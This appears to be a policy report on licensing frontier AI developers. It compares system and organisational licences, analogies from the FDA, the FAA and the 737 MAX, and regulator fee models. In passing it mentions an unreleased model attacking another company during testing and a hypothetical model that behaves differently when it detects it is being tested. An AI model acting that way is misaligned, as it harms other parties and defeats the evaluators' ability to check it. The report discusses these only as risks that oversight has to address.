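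Medical devices are the closest match to licensed AI, because high-risk ones need the FDA's approval before sale. Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first device of each kind took about 7.2 months (34%) longer to approve than later ones. Small firms were less likely to introduce the first device, which fits the idea that they are least able to bear a long wait. The novelty of the technology explained little of the delay, but approval times fell once the FDA had published objective guidelines.

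A company with a new kind of AI model could face the same disadvantage, especially if the regulator were still developing its tests. Stern's findings suggest that publishing the tests early would help. But she compared devices that all needed approval, so her results can't show how many companies would have entered the market without that requirement. Guha and colleagues cite a median cost of $1.141 billion to bring a new drug to market, though that figure covers research and failed drugs as well as regulation.

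The evidence on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, is more dramatic. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps left the store after the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. Truth on the Market cites a smaller fall of 33% in new apps.

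In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for visitors in the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than Google or Facebook, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, though it persisted in advertising.

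The GDPR is not a licence, and it applies to millions of organisations. App makers resemble the start-ups that build products on other companies' models, so the two GDPR studies are a warning about broad schemes such as ControlAI's application licence. They are much weaker evidence about a rule that covers five frontier developers.

Peter Blair and Bobby Chung's *How Much of Barrier to Entry Is Occupational Licensing?* (2019) compares workers on either side of state borders where one state licenses an occupation and its neighbour doesn't. Workers on both sides face similar local conditions. Licensing reduced the number of people working in the occupation by 17% to 27% on average.

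This is good evidence that a licence keeps people out, but the percentages don't transfer to AI. Months of compulsory training can put off a would-be barber, whereas a frontier developer has already committed hundreds of millions of dollars. We also can't tell from lower entry whether the public is worse off. Guha and colleagues cite research in which licensing improved the quality of care in previously unregulated health occupations, and other research in which tightening the requirements brought diminishing gains.

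### Could thresholds or subsidies protect small firms?

Supporters of licensing often reply that training costs already exclude most firms. *Certified Safe* estimated that training a frontier model cost around $100 million in 2024 and would cost $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. A $5 million licence would add 5% to the 2024 cost and 0.5% to the 2027 cost, and a firm that can raise $1 billion would not give up over another $5 million.

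That convincingly answers the fixed-cost example for frontier developers, but it doesn't address long delays or the risk that a regulator refuses the licence, both of which could put off investors. And when a market has only about five competitors, losing a possible sixth matters more than losing one barber among thousands.

The usual way to spare small firms the burden of licensing is to set a threshold below which they need no licence. A threshold based on revenue or users protects them most directly, but it can miss a dangerous newcomer. In 2023, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed licences for platforms with large sales and many users. As Guha and colleagues point out, OpenAI was relatively obscure before it released ChatGPT, so such a rule would not have covered the release. The FRONTIER Act's financial thresholds have a similar weakness.

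A threshold based on computing power would apply to a fast-growing company before it had any customers. But smaller models keep matching the performance of older, larger ones, so a fixed threshold gradually exempts models as capable as those it once covered. If the regulator lowers the threshold to include them, smaller companies start to need licences.

Open-weight models are harder to regulate with either a revenue threshold or a computing threshold. A revenue threshold could exempt the developer of a dangerous model, because a developer that gives its model away may have almost no revenue. A computing threshold would cover that developer, but not somebody who later removed the model's safeguards, which takes very little computing power. The regulator could hold the original developer responsible for such changes, but the developer might then stop publishing its weights. Start-ups that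 build on free models would then have to pay for a closed one, even though they were exempt from the licence.

It would be better to require a licence based on how dangerous the model could be, and to use the company's size only to decide how much help it gets. The regulator could fund this help with fees from the largest developers. If ten small applicants each faced $5 million in costs, covering those costs in full would take $50 million a year. Split between five companies with annual revenue of $50 billion each, that is $10 million per company, or 0.02% of its revenue.

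The subsidy would have to cover the tests as well as the application fee. The FDA can already waive the fee for a small company's first drug application, but the fee is only a few million dollars and the trials usually cost much more. An AI regulator could lend applicants testing tools and computing power. It could also promise a decision by a fixed date, since a subsidy doesn't make up for the months a start-up loses waiting. The deadline would help only if the regulator had enough staff to meet it without approving models it hadn't properly checked.

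The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Paper launch*, a post by a contributor to *Frontier AI Regulation*, accepts that the anti-competition criticism is reasonable. It still says some form of licensing will probably be necessary, but calls for combining it with competition law and liability, which critics propose as alternatives to a licence. The competition rules would be meant to prevent abuses of market dominance, and licensed developers would remain liable for some harms so that they couldn't treat the licence as a formality.

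### What data would settle the question?

The first step is to measure what compliance costs companies of different sizes. Illinois's compulsory audits could provide early figures if developers had to publish what they spent. A licensing agency should also record how long each decision takes and whether the applicant has applied before. If newcomers waited much longer than established developers for decisions on similar models, that would support the case against licensing.

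A second set of figures would cover companies that need no licence. Researchers could count the start-ups that build on open-weight models before and after a law takes effect, and check whether developers keep their training runs just below the threshold. There are enough of these start-ups for a study like the ones on the GDPR, but too few frontier developers, since a single entrant would change their total by about 20%.

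The benefits are harder to measure. The regulator would need to publish how many models it found dangerous after their developers were ready to release them. Researchers would also need to know how soon an unlicensed or foreign model matched each model the regulator held back. If that usually took three months, the licence would usually give defenders three extra months, and Congress could compare that benefit with the losses the delay caused everyone else.

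## Should the licence cover the system or the organisation?

The burden of licensing depends a lot on how often a company has to apply. A developer would need a new system licence for every new model, and perhaps for every update, but might face only one examination a year under an organisational licence. The two types of licence also let a regulator catch different problems.

A regulator that tests a model learns how the model behaves, at least under test conditions. But the test covers one version on one date, and the developer may change the model a week later. The regulator also learns little about models that the developer uses only internally. Examining the organisation can cover training, security and internal use, but it doesn't test the models themselves. A developer with excellent procedures can still release a dangerous model because its tests missed something or its managers were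 in a hurry.

| What goes wrong | With a system licence | With an organisational licence |
|---|---|---|
| A new model can help someone make a pathogen | The regulator's tests may reveal this before release | The regulator relies on the company's own tests |
| An update makes an approved model more dangerous | Covered only if the update needs a new application | Covered if the company has to assess its updates properly |
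| An unreleased model attacks another company during a test, as at Hugging Face | Not covered if the licence applies only at release | Covered if the examination includes internal use |
| A spy steals the weights | Covered only if the licence has security conditions | Covered |
| The company cuts its safety team after approval | Usually not covered until the next application | Covered at the next examination, or sooner if the company must report it |

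### The case for regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that frontier AI law should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Ball also designed the opt-in certification scheme described earlier, and Ramakrishnan is a law professor at Yale.

Much of Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper is about the trigger, the fact that brings somebody under the law. In many bills, the trigger is the amount of computing power used to train a model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set the threshold at 10^26 operations as a rough proxy for the next generation of models. In September of that year, OpenAI released o1, which performs better when it has more computing power to work through a question. The smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models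 at coding and mathematics, though Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the threshold.

Training compute is also hard to count. A regulator would have to decide whether to include failed training runs, or the compute another model used to generate training data. If a model keeps learning after release, all its everyday use might count as training. And if a regulated model produces a more efficient design, its developer could use the design to train a powerful successor below the threshold.

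A law could instead apply to any model with dangerous capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would give developers a reason not to look for those capabilities.

They also reject regulating uses as the main approach. Users can rarely detect a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training, and laws on uses can cover a huge range of harmless activity. Under HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, an employer that advertised a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm would affect who saw the advertisement.

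Their sample trigger would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an example, and a legislature could count only spending on computing power or combine several tests. Unlike the upper tiers of the FRONTIER Act, the sample has no revenue condition, so it would also cover a lab that met the spending threshold but had no sales.

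Why regulate AI developers more like banks than like drug companies? Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory because of something the manufacturer does later. A failure inside a bank, however, can make a safe product risky overnight. A chatbot that runs on its developer's servers is more like the bank account, since the developer can change it or fail to protect it at any time. (The comparison works less well for open-weight models. Once the weights are public, the developer's later conduct matters much less.)

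Some dangers also come from combining the company's models. In one of the paper's examples, a developer has a highly capable agent that lacks secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has it. A regulator that tested each model alone could miss what they can do together.

One objection is that a company could split its spending between subsidiaries to keep each one below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. Their reply seems right for the largest developers, although a company near the threshold could still argue about which spending counts as AI research.

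The more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities might spread to companies well behind the frontier. The paper accepts that regulating large developers would then be insufficient, but says it would still be necessary because the newest models would carry risks of their own. For everyone else, it suggests investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure and warns that strict controls on possessing models would threaten personal liberty. The authors admit that "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate the remaining systems. A firm that spent $200 million to match last year's best model would therefore escape the $1 billion trigger, even if that model was dangerous.

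The paper describes possible duties ranging from disclosure to the continuous inspections and operating licences of nuclear power, but it doesn't call for a licence. Between those extremes, a developer might have to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board. A legislature could also use the spending trigger to decide which companies to cover, and then require those companies to get approval for each model.

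### How aviation uses both

Aviation regulators license both the product and the company. In the United States, a type certificate approves the design of an aircraft, and a production certificate approves the manufacturer's system for building copies of it. Each finished aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate before it can fly.

An accident in January 2024 shows why the production certificate matters. A panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because the bolts that should have held it were missing. The approved design included the bolts, so another review of the design would not have helped. The FAA instead stopped Boeing from increasing 737 MAX production until its quality control improved. An AI developer can copy a model with almost no effort, so its equivalent of a production certificate would cover how it trains, protects and operates its models.

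*Certified Safe* models its AI scheme on the type certificate and praises the FAA's record, citing only two deaths in American commercial aviation from 2010 to 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. (In January 2025, after the paper was published, a collision over Washington killed 67 people.) But the figure excludes the 346 people who died in Indonesia and Ethiopia on two aircraft that the FAA had certified.

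### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

The FAA approved the first 737 MAX in March 2017 by amending the type certificate of an aircraft it had first certified in 1967. To deal with the effects of larger engines, Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically based on a reading from a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings triggered it repeatedly, and the pilots could not recover.

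The FAA delegates much of its checking to manufacturers under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. At Boeing, for example, selected employees decide on the FAA's behalf whether parts of a design comply with its rules, while Boeing continues to pay them. The FAA therefore doesn't have to hire its own experts on every system, and an AI regulator would be tempted to delegate for the same reason.

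*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found serious problems with the FAA's delegation of authority to Boeing employees. In 2013, an employee with delegated authority agreed with a plan to describe MCAS, the plane's new flight-control software, as part of an existing function, which would avoid stricter certification and more pilot training. In 2016, an employee in the same role raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and MCAS activating repeatedly. Boeing didn't make adequate changes, and nobody passed the concerns to the FAA. The faulty data and repeated activation both contributed to the crashes.

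Even if the FAA had done all the work itself, that might not have been enough. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also found cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's technical experts and sided with Boeing. In a draft survey of the agency's safety staff, 43% of respondents thought the FAA delegated too much, and 49% did not expect it to address safety concerns.

The Department of Transportation OIG, the department's internal watchdog, found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, told reporters, according to Good Morning America, that "the problem is it was compliant and not safe, and people died". The OIG also found that the FAA's guidance dealt poorly with new technology in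 existing aircraft, and that the delegation programme failed to make sure Boeing's delegates were independent enough.

Congress responded in December 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve individual delegates and barring their supervisors from interfering with their work. An AI law could include both protections from the start, and also require delegates to report safety concerns directly to the regulator. The Department of Transportation OIG also recommended that the FAA update its Changed Product Rule, which sets the standards a modified aircraft must meet, but still lists that recommendation as open.

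### The FDA's attempt to certify software makers

The FDA has tried something close to an organisational licence. In 2017, it launched Pre-Cert, a pilot programme for companies that make medical software, such as apps that help diagnose a disease. These companies update their products often, and the FDA's rules date from 1976. Under Pre-Cert, the agency would examine the developer first. If it trusted the developer, it would ask for less evidence about each product, or in some cases none before sale.

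More than 100 companies expressed interest, and the FDA chose nine: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. It limited the number to nine mainly because a federal agency needs approval from the White House budget office to put the same questions to ten or more organisations.

The FDA sent staff to each company for two days, according to Mezher's *Companies Reflect on First Steps in Digital Health Pre-Cert Program* (2018). The FDA's *Digital Health Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Program* lists this examination as one of four parts of the plan. In the other three, the agency would decide what review a product needed, carry out a shorter review, and monitor how the product performed in use.

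The FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) lists 12 things the agency appraised, including leadership, risk management, testing, and how the company controlled changes to its software. The agency also identified 250 possible measures, such as complaints, defects and how often a company had to withdraw a release. It found that measures of how well the processes worked were more informative than the company's written procedures alone. An AI regulator could similarly track how long a developer takes to block a reported way round its safeguards.

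The FDA had not settled its criteria before the first appraisals, so the results were too vague to support regulatory decisions. Product reviewers also found summaries of the appraisals confusing unless the summaries were very short or very detailed.

The legal problems were worse. To test the approach on real products, the FDA had to use its existing route for new types of device. Each approval by that route creates rules for similar devices from any manufacturer, so the agency could not limit the new treatment to the nine companies it had examined. Few suitable products came up, and the FDA could not make the companies provide more information than the law already required. It concluded that the model was not practical under its existing powers and that Congress would have to change the law. *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, an article from RAPS, a professional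 society for regulatory specialists, notes that at least one expert had warned the agency of this early on.

For AI, the finding about product reviews may matter more than the legal one. The FDA concluded that examining the company could not replace separate reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and that those reviews were especially valuable for risky or novel devices. It was also not ready to identify low-risk devices for which an organisational appraisal would be enough. These conclusions were the agency's judgement after a small pilot, not a measured error rate. Still, a frontier model has much more in common with a novel, high-risk device than with a simple health app, so the pilot is a good reason not to rely on an organisational licence alone.

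Companies can also change as much as their products do. Google bought Fitbit in 2021, and Pear Therapeutics filed for bankruptcy in 2023. An organisational licence should therefore require a new examination when the company changes owner or loses most of its safety staff.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

AI companies can already get a voluntary certificate for how they are organised. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers a company's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for handling AI risks. The company has to assess the risks and effects of its systems, choose controls, check whether they work and correct problems. It can omit controls on the standard's list if it explains why. The standard doesn't set a maximum level of danger for a model.

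ISO writes the standard but does not issue certificates. The company hires a certification body, which normally does the audit in two stages. Auditors first read the documents and decide whether the company is ready. They then interview staff and examine records to see whether people follow the procedures. The company has to deal with any serious failure before it gets a certificate. The certificate lasts three years, with a smaller audit at least once a year.

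If a developer's policy requires managers to sign off a biological risk assessment before each release, the auditor would look for the signed assessments but would not ask the model for help with a pathogen. The certificate also covers only the activities within its stated scope, so a certificate for a cloud service may not apply to the laboratory that trains the model.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained the certificate. Google and Microsoft also hold certificates for some of their AI services, including Microsoft 365 Copilot. Anthropic's would normally still have been valid in June 2026, but the Commerce Department could not have used it to judge whether Fable was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. The standard could be a useful starting point for an organisational licence. A regulator would need to add minimum security requirements and access to internal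 models, and check that the company's tests work.

### How much reviewing would updates require?

Suppose a developer releases four new models and 20 updates a year, and each review takes 30 days, the maximum in Hassabis's proposal. If every release needs a system licence, the developer would go through 24 reviews a year, or 720 days of review, with about two under way at once on average.

The alternative is to examine the company once a year and review only the four new models. The model reviews together take 120 days, so if the company examination takes 90 days (an invented figure), the total is 210 days.

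| Scheme | New models | Updates | Company | Total review-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| License every release | 120 | 600 | 0 | 720 |
| Examine the company and review new models | 120 | 0 | 90 | 210 |
| As above, but also review three major updates and spend a day on each of the others | 120 | 107 | 90 | 317 |

The company examination would have to take more than 600 days to cancel out the saving in the second row. But the saving comes entirely from not reviewing the 20 updates, one of which might be dangerous. Fable's developer, for example, could weaken the model's safeguards in an update without training a new model.

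A developer that makes 20 updates a year has a new one ready about every 18 days. If each update needed its own licence, the next would be ready before the regulator had approved the last, and more staff wouldn't solve this. The developer would probably combine several updates into one large one, which is harder to examine.

### When should an update need a new licence?

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose disclosure rules that don't depend on defining a "new model". A developer would report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in its systems. Between reports, it would have to disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase capabilities or the risk of severe harm, whether it called the result a new model or an update. This works well for disclosure, but a system licence covers a particular system, so the regulator still has to define when a changed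 model falls outside it.

Computing power is a poor basis for deciding when a modified model counts as a new one. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally becomes responsible for a new one only if the change takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A company can remove a model's safeguards with far less than that.

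A better rule would look at what the update does. The developer would need new approval if it did any of the following:

- released a version that scored higher on a fixed set of danger tests than the licence allows
- removed or weakened a safeguard on which the approval depended
- gave the model much more freedom or power to act, for example by letting hundreds of copies work together or giving each answer far more computing power
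- published the weights, or offered the model to a group of users that the regulator had not considered

The developer could release any other update after running the tests and notifying the regulator. It could release an urgent security fix immediately and file the test results within a couple of days.

The regulator should compare each update with the last version it approved, not the last version released. Otherwise, if the licence allowed a rise of up to five points on a danger test without review, ten updates of four points each would add 40 points unreviewed. The 737 MAX was the twelfth variant of the original 737, so this kind of drift is a real possibility.

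The developer would usually be the first to decide whether an update was minor, which is risky, as Boeing's description of MCAS shows. The regulator should therefore retest a random sample of the updates labelled minor. If it retested five out of 20, a developer that mislabelled one would have a 25% chance of being caught, and one that mislabelled three would have about a 60% chance, assuming that a retest always revealed the mislabelling. The penalty would have to be large enough to deter a developer with only a 25% chance of being caught.

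### What evidence would settle the choice?

The FDA planned to compare its usual product reviews with mock applications based on appraisals of the companies, but too few products were available. An AI regulator could run a similar comparison using updates to AI systems. If five developers each released 20 updates a year, the regulator would have 100 cases a year to compare.

For a year, the regulator could examine each company, predict which of its updates would fail the danger tests, and then test all 100 without holding up their release. If the companies that did well in the examination had almost no failures, the regulator could safely review fewer of their updates. If their updates failed about as often as everyone else's, the examination would be a poor substitute for testing. Dangerous failures might be too rare for a one-year trial, in which case the regulator could also count less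 serious ones, such as safeguards that stopped working.

Incident reports would help the regulator decide how much to spend on each kind of licence. If most serious incidents began with stolen weights or models that the developer had never released, the regulator should put more of its staff into examining companies. If most began with a capability that the developer had missed in a public model, it should put them into testing models. The reports would have to record which version of the model was involved and when the regulator last approved it, or nobody could tell whether an update had caused the problem.

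## Who pays: the fee models and how each works

A regulator that inspects companies, tests their models and spot-checks their updates needs hundreds of specialists and a lot of computing power. As an invented example, suppose it costs $300 million a year and regulates five developers, with annual revenues of $60 billion, $40 billion, $10 billion, $1 billion and $0.1 billion. That budget is less than a third of what the United States spends on regulating nuclear power. How the money is raised affects which developers can afford a licence and how much income the regulator loses when it refuses one.

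### General taxation

Congress could pay the $300 million, which is less than a dollar per American. The smallest developer would owe nothing, and the regulator's income would not depend on how many models it approved.

Funding from Congress is unreliable because Congress can change its mind every year. The June draft of the FRONTIER Act, for example, authorised $100 million a year for its new office, but the July bill did not. California's legislators removed the power to charge fees from SB 813, so the agency that approves verifiers there will probably compete with schools and roads for money.

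Some work has no obvious customer, so even industry-funded regulators usually need some tax money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has to recover nearly all its costs from the companies it regulates. But the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) excludes $152.6 million of the agency's $971.5 million budget from that requirement. The excluded amount includes $14.2 million to support states that regulate radioactive materials themselves, $13.7 million for fees that non-profit educational institutions don't have to pay, and $10.4 million that the NRC doesn't recover from small businesses. An AI regulator could likewise use tax money to cover university laboratories and research into better tests.

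### Flat licence fees

The simplest fee model divides the regulator's budget equally among licence holders. In the example, each developer pays $60 million, which is 0.1% of the largest firm's revenue and 60% of the smallest's.

The smallest firm would almost certainly give up its licence, and the other four would then owe $75 million each, which is 7.5% of revenue for the firm that earns $1 billion. If that firm left too, only the three largest developers would remain, each paying $100 million to cover the regulator's $300 million.

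The NRC charges power reactors a flat annual fee. In fiscal year 2026, it needed to collect $527.6 million in annual fees from 95 reactors, so it charged $5.554 million for each one. Equal shares are reasonable because large reactors are similar businesses, and each earns hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The NRC has a variable fee for small modular reactors, based on how much power they produce, but none is operating yet. Congress has capped the annual reactor fee at its 2015 level plus inflation, which now comes to $6.537 million.

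AI developers differ from one another far more than reactors do. A flat fee would suit a market with only the three largest firms in the example, but it would also help push smaller firms out.

### Hourly charges plus an annual fee

The NRC also charges applicants for the time its staff spend on their applications. It works out the hourly rate like this:

Hourly rate = (pay of the staff who do the work + programme support + agency overheads) ÷ hours those staff spend on that work

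For 2026, that is ($361.3 million + $115.3 million + $312.3 million) ÷ 2,343,090 hours, or about $337 an hour. Support and overheads account for more than half of it. Congress wanted to make licensing cheaper for advanced reactors, so their developers pay a reduced rate of $154 an hour, which covers only the direct pay of reactor staff. The NRC excluded $19.4 million from fee recovery to make up the difference.

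The full rate rose from $318 the year before, mainly because the NRC expected to lose the equivalent of about 121 full-time staff, largely through a federal resignation programme. Overheads hardly changed but had to be spread over fewer hours. Fee funding did not protect the NRC from a government-wide staff cut, and it meant applicants paid more for each remaining hour.

Hourly charges don't cover work that benefits the whole industry, such as writing rules. The NRC therefore estimates its income from hourly charges and other service fees, then recovers the rest of its costs through annual fees. In 2026, it expected $188.2 million from service fees and $630.6 million from annual fees, about 23% and 77% of the total.

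With the same split, the AI regulator would collect $69 million for its services and $231 million in annual fees. If it divided the annual fees equally, each developer would owe $46.2 million, which is 46% of the smallest developer's revenue, before any charge for reviewing its model. A 10,000-hour review would add $3.37 million. If the annual fees were proportional to revenue, the smallest developer would pay about $0.2 million in annual fees and $3.37 million for the review, or 3.6% of its revenue in total.

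A regulator that bills by the hour earns the same whether it approves or refuses an application. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also gains little by working slowly, because Congress sets its total budget. If it bills more hours, it mostly just collects less in annual fees. Hourly billing is a bigger concern for the applicant, which doesn't know the final bill when it applies.

#### What happens when the government caps the bill

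In May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that called for fixed caps on the NRC's service fees. The caps took effect on 1 October 2026. The NRC sets a cap for each type of application, based on the hours it expects the review to take, and lowers it for simpler cases. If a review costs more than the cap, neither the applicant nor the other licence holders pay the extra.

The cap can rise only because of "applicant failure". An applicant failure is something that a diligent applicant could reasonably have controlled, that the NRC didn't cause, and that leads to a substantial delay or a significant increase in work.

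Some commenters on the draft rule warned that staff would avoid work that might exceed a cap, and that applicants might delay. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission disagreed, and expects the caps to make staff look for the most serious safety issues early. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank that supports advanced reactors, objected that no statute authorises the caps. It pointed out that Congress funds the reduced hourly rate through appropriations but has provided no money for reviews that exceed their caps.

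This would be a bigger problem for AI, because it is much harder to predict how long a review will take. Suppose that after 10,000 hours, the testers discover that a model behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested, and they need another 4,000 hours, costing about $1.35 million, to find out why. If the developer has been diligent, the regulator would have to find the money elsewhere under the NRC's definition. It would then have a financial reason to stop testing just as the results became worrying.

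### Application fees with review deadlines

The FDA charges drug companies a fixed price per application instead of an hourly rate. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, a company pays once when it applies and then pays a "program fee" every year for each approved product. FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* gives these rates:

| Fee | 2026 fiscal year | 2027 fiscal year |
|---|---|---|
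| Application with clinical data | $4,682,003 | $4,600,753 |
| Application without clinical data | $2,341,002 | $2,300,376 |
| Annual program fee per product | $442,213 | $416,857 |

The FDA starts with the total it needs to raise. By statute, 20% must come from application fees and 80% from program fees, according to a notice in the Federal Register. The FDA then divides each part by the number of payments it expects. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* puts the base revenue for 2027 at $1.515 billion before inflation and other adjustments, almost 6% more than in 2026. The individual fees still fell, perhaps because the FDA expects to collect them from more companies and on more products.

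The number of applications varies a lot from year to year, so the FDA uses a ten-year average, according to Lachman Consultants' *PDUFA User Fees Announced for 2027* (2026). But Citeline's *US FDA Corrects Errors, Limits PDUFA Application Fee Increase* reports that the agency forgot to account for refunds and waivers in its 2023 and 2024 calculations. An AI regulator would have no ten-year record to average. If it expected 20 applications and received 16, it would collect a fifth less in application fees than planned.

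In return for the money, the FDA commits to review deadlines. It aims to decide 90% of standard new drug applications within ten months of accepting them for review. ControlAI argues for copying this arrangement, partly on the grounds that fees would help "to ensure prompt regulatory action".

A company can't reclaim its fee just because the FDA misses the deadline. But Congress must renew the fee programme every five years, and the FDA's *FY 2023* financial plan covers a period that ends in September 2027. A record of late decisions would give drug companies a good reason to ask Congress for different terms. The FDA is therefore under pressure to decide quickly, though it can meet the deadline by either approving or refusing an application.

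### What does one refusal cost?

Suppose the five AI developers submit 20 models a year between them, and application fees fund the regulator's entire budget. Each application would then cost $15 million, or 15% of the smallest firm's revenue. That is a heavy burden on entrants, even before counting refusals.

If the developer pays only after approval, one refusal costs the regulator $15 million, or 5% of its budget. At FINRA's average cost of $260,000 per employee, that sum would pay for about 58 people. A manager deciding a borderline case would know that a refusal could lead to colleagues losing their jobs.

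The regulator can avoid most of this by charging on submission, as the FDA does, so that a refusal doesn't reduce its fee income that year. But a developer that had planned four applications a year might submit only two after a refusal, and the regulator would lose $30 million a year in fees.

Annual fees on approved models again give the regulator a financial reason to approve. If its fee income were split 20/80 between applications and approved models, as the FDA's is, it would raise $60 million from 20 applications at $3 million each and $240 million from annual fees. With 40 models on the market, each would pay $6 million a year. Refusing a model that would have stayed on sale for two years would therefore cost the regulator $12 million.

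However, the FDA recalculates its fees every year to reach its revenue target. If the AI regulator did the same, developers would pay about $6.15 million for each of the remaining 39 models. The regulator's income would soon recover, so the refusal would cost it almost nothing and the other developers a little. The regulator's financial incentive to approve models therefore depends much more on whether it can reset its fees than on whether it charges for applications.

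The actual FDA fees work the same way. Lachman Consultants' *Get Ready for PDUFA Program Fee Invoices for 2027* (2026) notes that one approved application can incur up to five program fees a year, for example when a drug comes in several strengths. At 2027 rates, five fees come to about $2.08 million a year, so their running total passes the application fee in the third year. The FDA would lose little revenue without that approval, because it would spread its revenue target over the other products.

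### A levy based on users

With a levy, the regulator doesn't need anybody to apply for anything. The EU uses one to pay for supervising the largest online platforms, such as Facebook and TikTok, under its Digital Services Act (DSA). According to SCL's *General Court annuls European Commission’s decisions setting supervisory fees* (2025), the European Commission bases the annual fee on how many people use each service in an average month. Roughly:

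Fee = cost of supervision × the service's users ÷ all services' users, up to a cap

The cap is 0.05% of the company's worldwide net income (profit) in the previous year. Most of the dispute makes sense only if 0.05% is a maximum, though some news reports, including one from Insurance Journal (2025), describe it as the rate. A company that makes a loss pays nothing, however many users it has. Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025) reports that Meta expected a bill of €11 million for 2024.

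Meta and TikTok challenged their 2023 fees. Arbiterz's *Meta, TikTok Win EU Tech Fee Court Battle* reports that they argued the method put too much of the burden on profitable companies, while loss-making rivals with many users avoided it.

They won on a narrower point. The EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set the fees for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok (de la Vega, 2025, *General Court annuls implementing decisions determining the supervisory fee*). The Commission had counted users with a method based on data from outside companies and attached that method to each decision. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the method was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act, a more formal kind of EU rule.

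The companies still had to pay. The court left the 2023 fees in place for up to 12 months after the judgments became final, so that the Commission could correct the procedure. The Star's *Meta, TikTok win challenge against EU tech fees, forcing regulators to recalculate* (2025) reports that the Commission took the ruling as confirmation that its method was sound. An AI regulator could avoid this kind of lawsuit by setting out in a binding rule, before it sends the first bill, how it counts users, revenue or computing power.

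The DSA formula would work badly for frontier AI, though. If the smallest developer in the example had a free chatbot and an eighth of all users, it would owe $37.5 million without a cap, over a third of its revenue. A developer that sold a far more dangerous model to a few hundred companies might owe almost nothing.

The cap would protect the small developer but leave the regulator underfunded. Even if all five firms made a profit of 20% of revenue, their combined profit would be $22.2 billion, and 0.05% of that is only $11.1 million. The regulator would be almost $289 million short. The shortfall would be larger if some of the developers made losses, as fast-growing AI companies often do.

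### A levy based on turnover

Annual revenue is a better base, because even a developer that loses money usually has some. The five developers have combined revenue of $111.1 billion, so a levy of about 0.27% would raise the $300 million. That is roughly double the rate FINRA's members pay in regulatory fees.

The smallest firm would owe $270,000 instead of $60 million, but the largest would supply 54% of the budget, and the two largest together would supply 90%. A regulator that revoked the largest firm's licence would lose $162 million a year until it raised the rate for the other firms to about 0.59%.

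The regulator could limit its dependence on one firm by capping each firm's share, say at 40% of the budget. Both of the largest firms would hit that cap, and the other three would have to make up the difference:

| Firm's revenue | Flat fee | Turnover levy | Levy with a 40% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60bn | $60m (0.1%) | $162m (0.27%) | $120m (0.2%) |
| $40bn | $60m (0.15%) | $108m (0.27%) | $120m (0.3%) |
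| $10bn | $60m (0.6%) | $27m (0.27%) | $54.1m (0.54%) |
| $1bn | $60m (6%) | $2.7m (0.27%) | $5.4m (0.54%) |
| $0.1bn | $60m (60%) | $0.27m (0.27%) | $0.54m (0.54%) |

The cap doubles the rate for the three smaller firms, although 0.54% is still far less than the smallest firm would pay under a flat fee. Exempting small firms is much cheaper. If the two smallest paid nothing, the regulator would have to make up less than $3 million in lost fees, and the rate for the other three would rise only from 0.270% to 0.273%.

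### What New York will charge AI developers

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires frontier developers to pay for their own oversight. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), will implement it.

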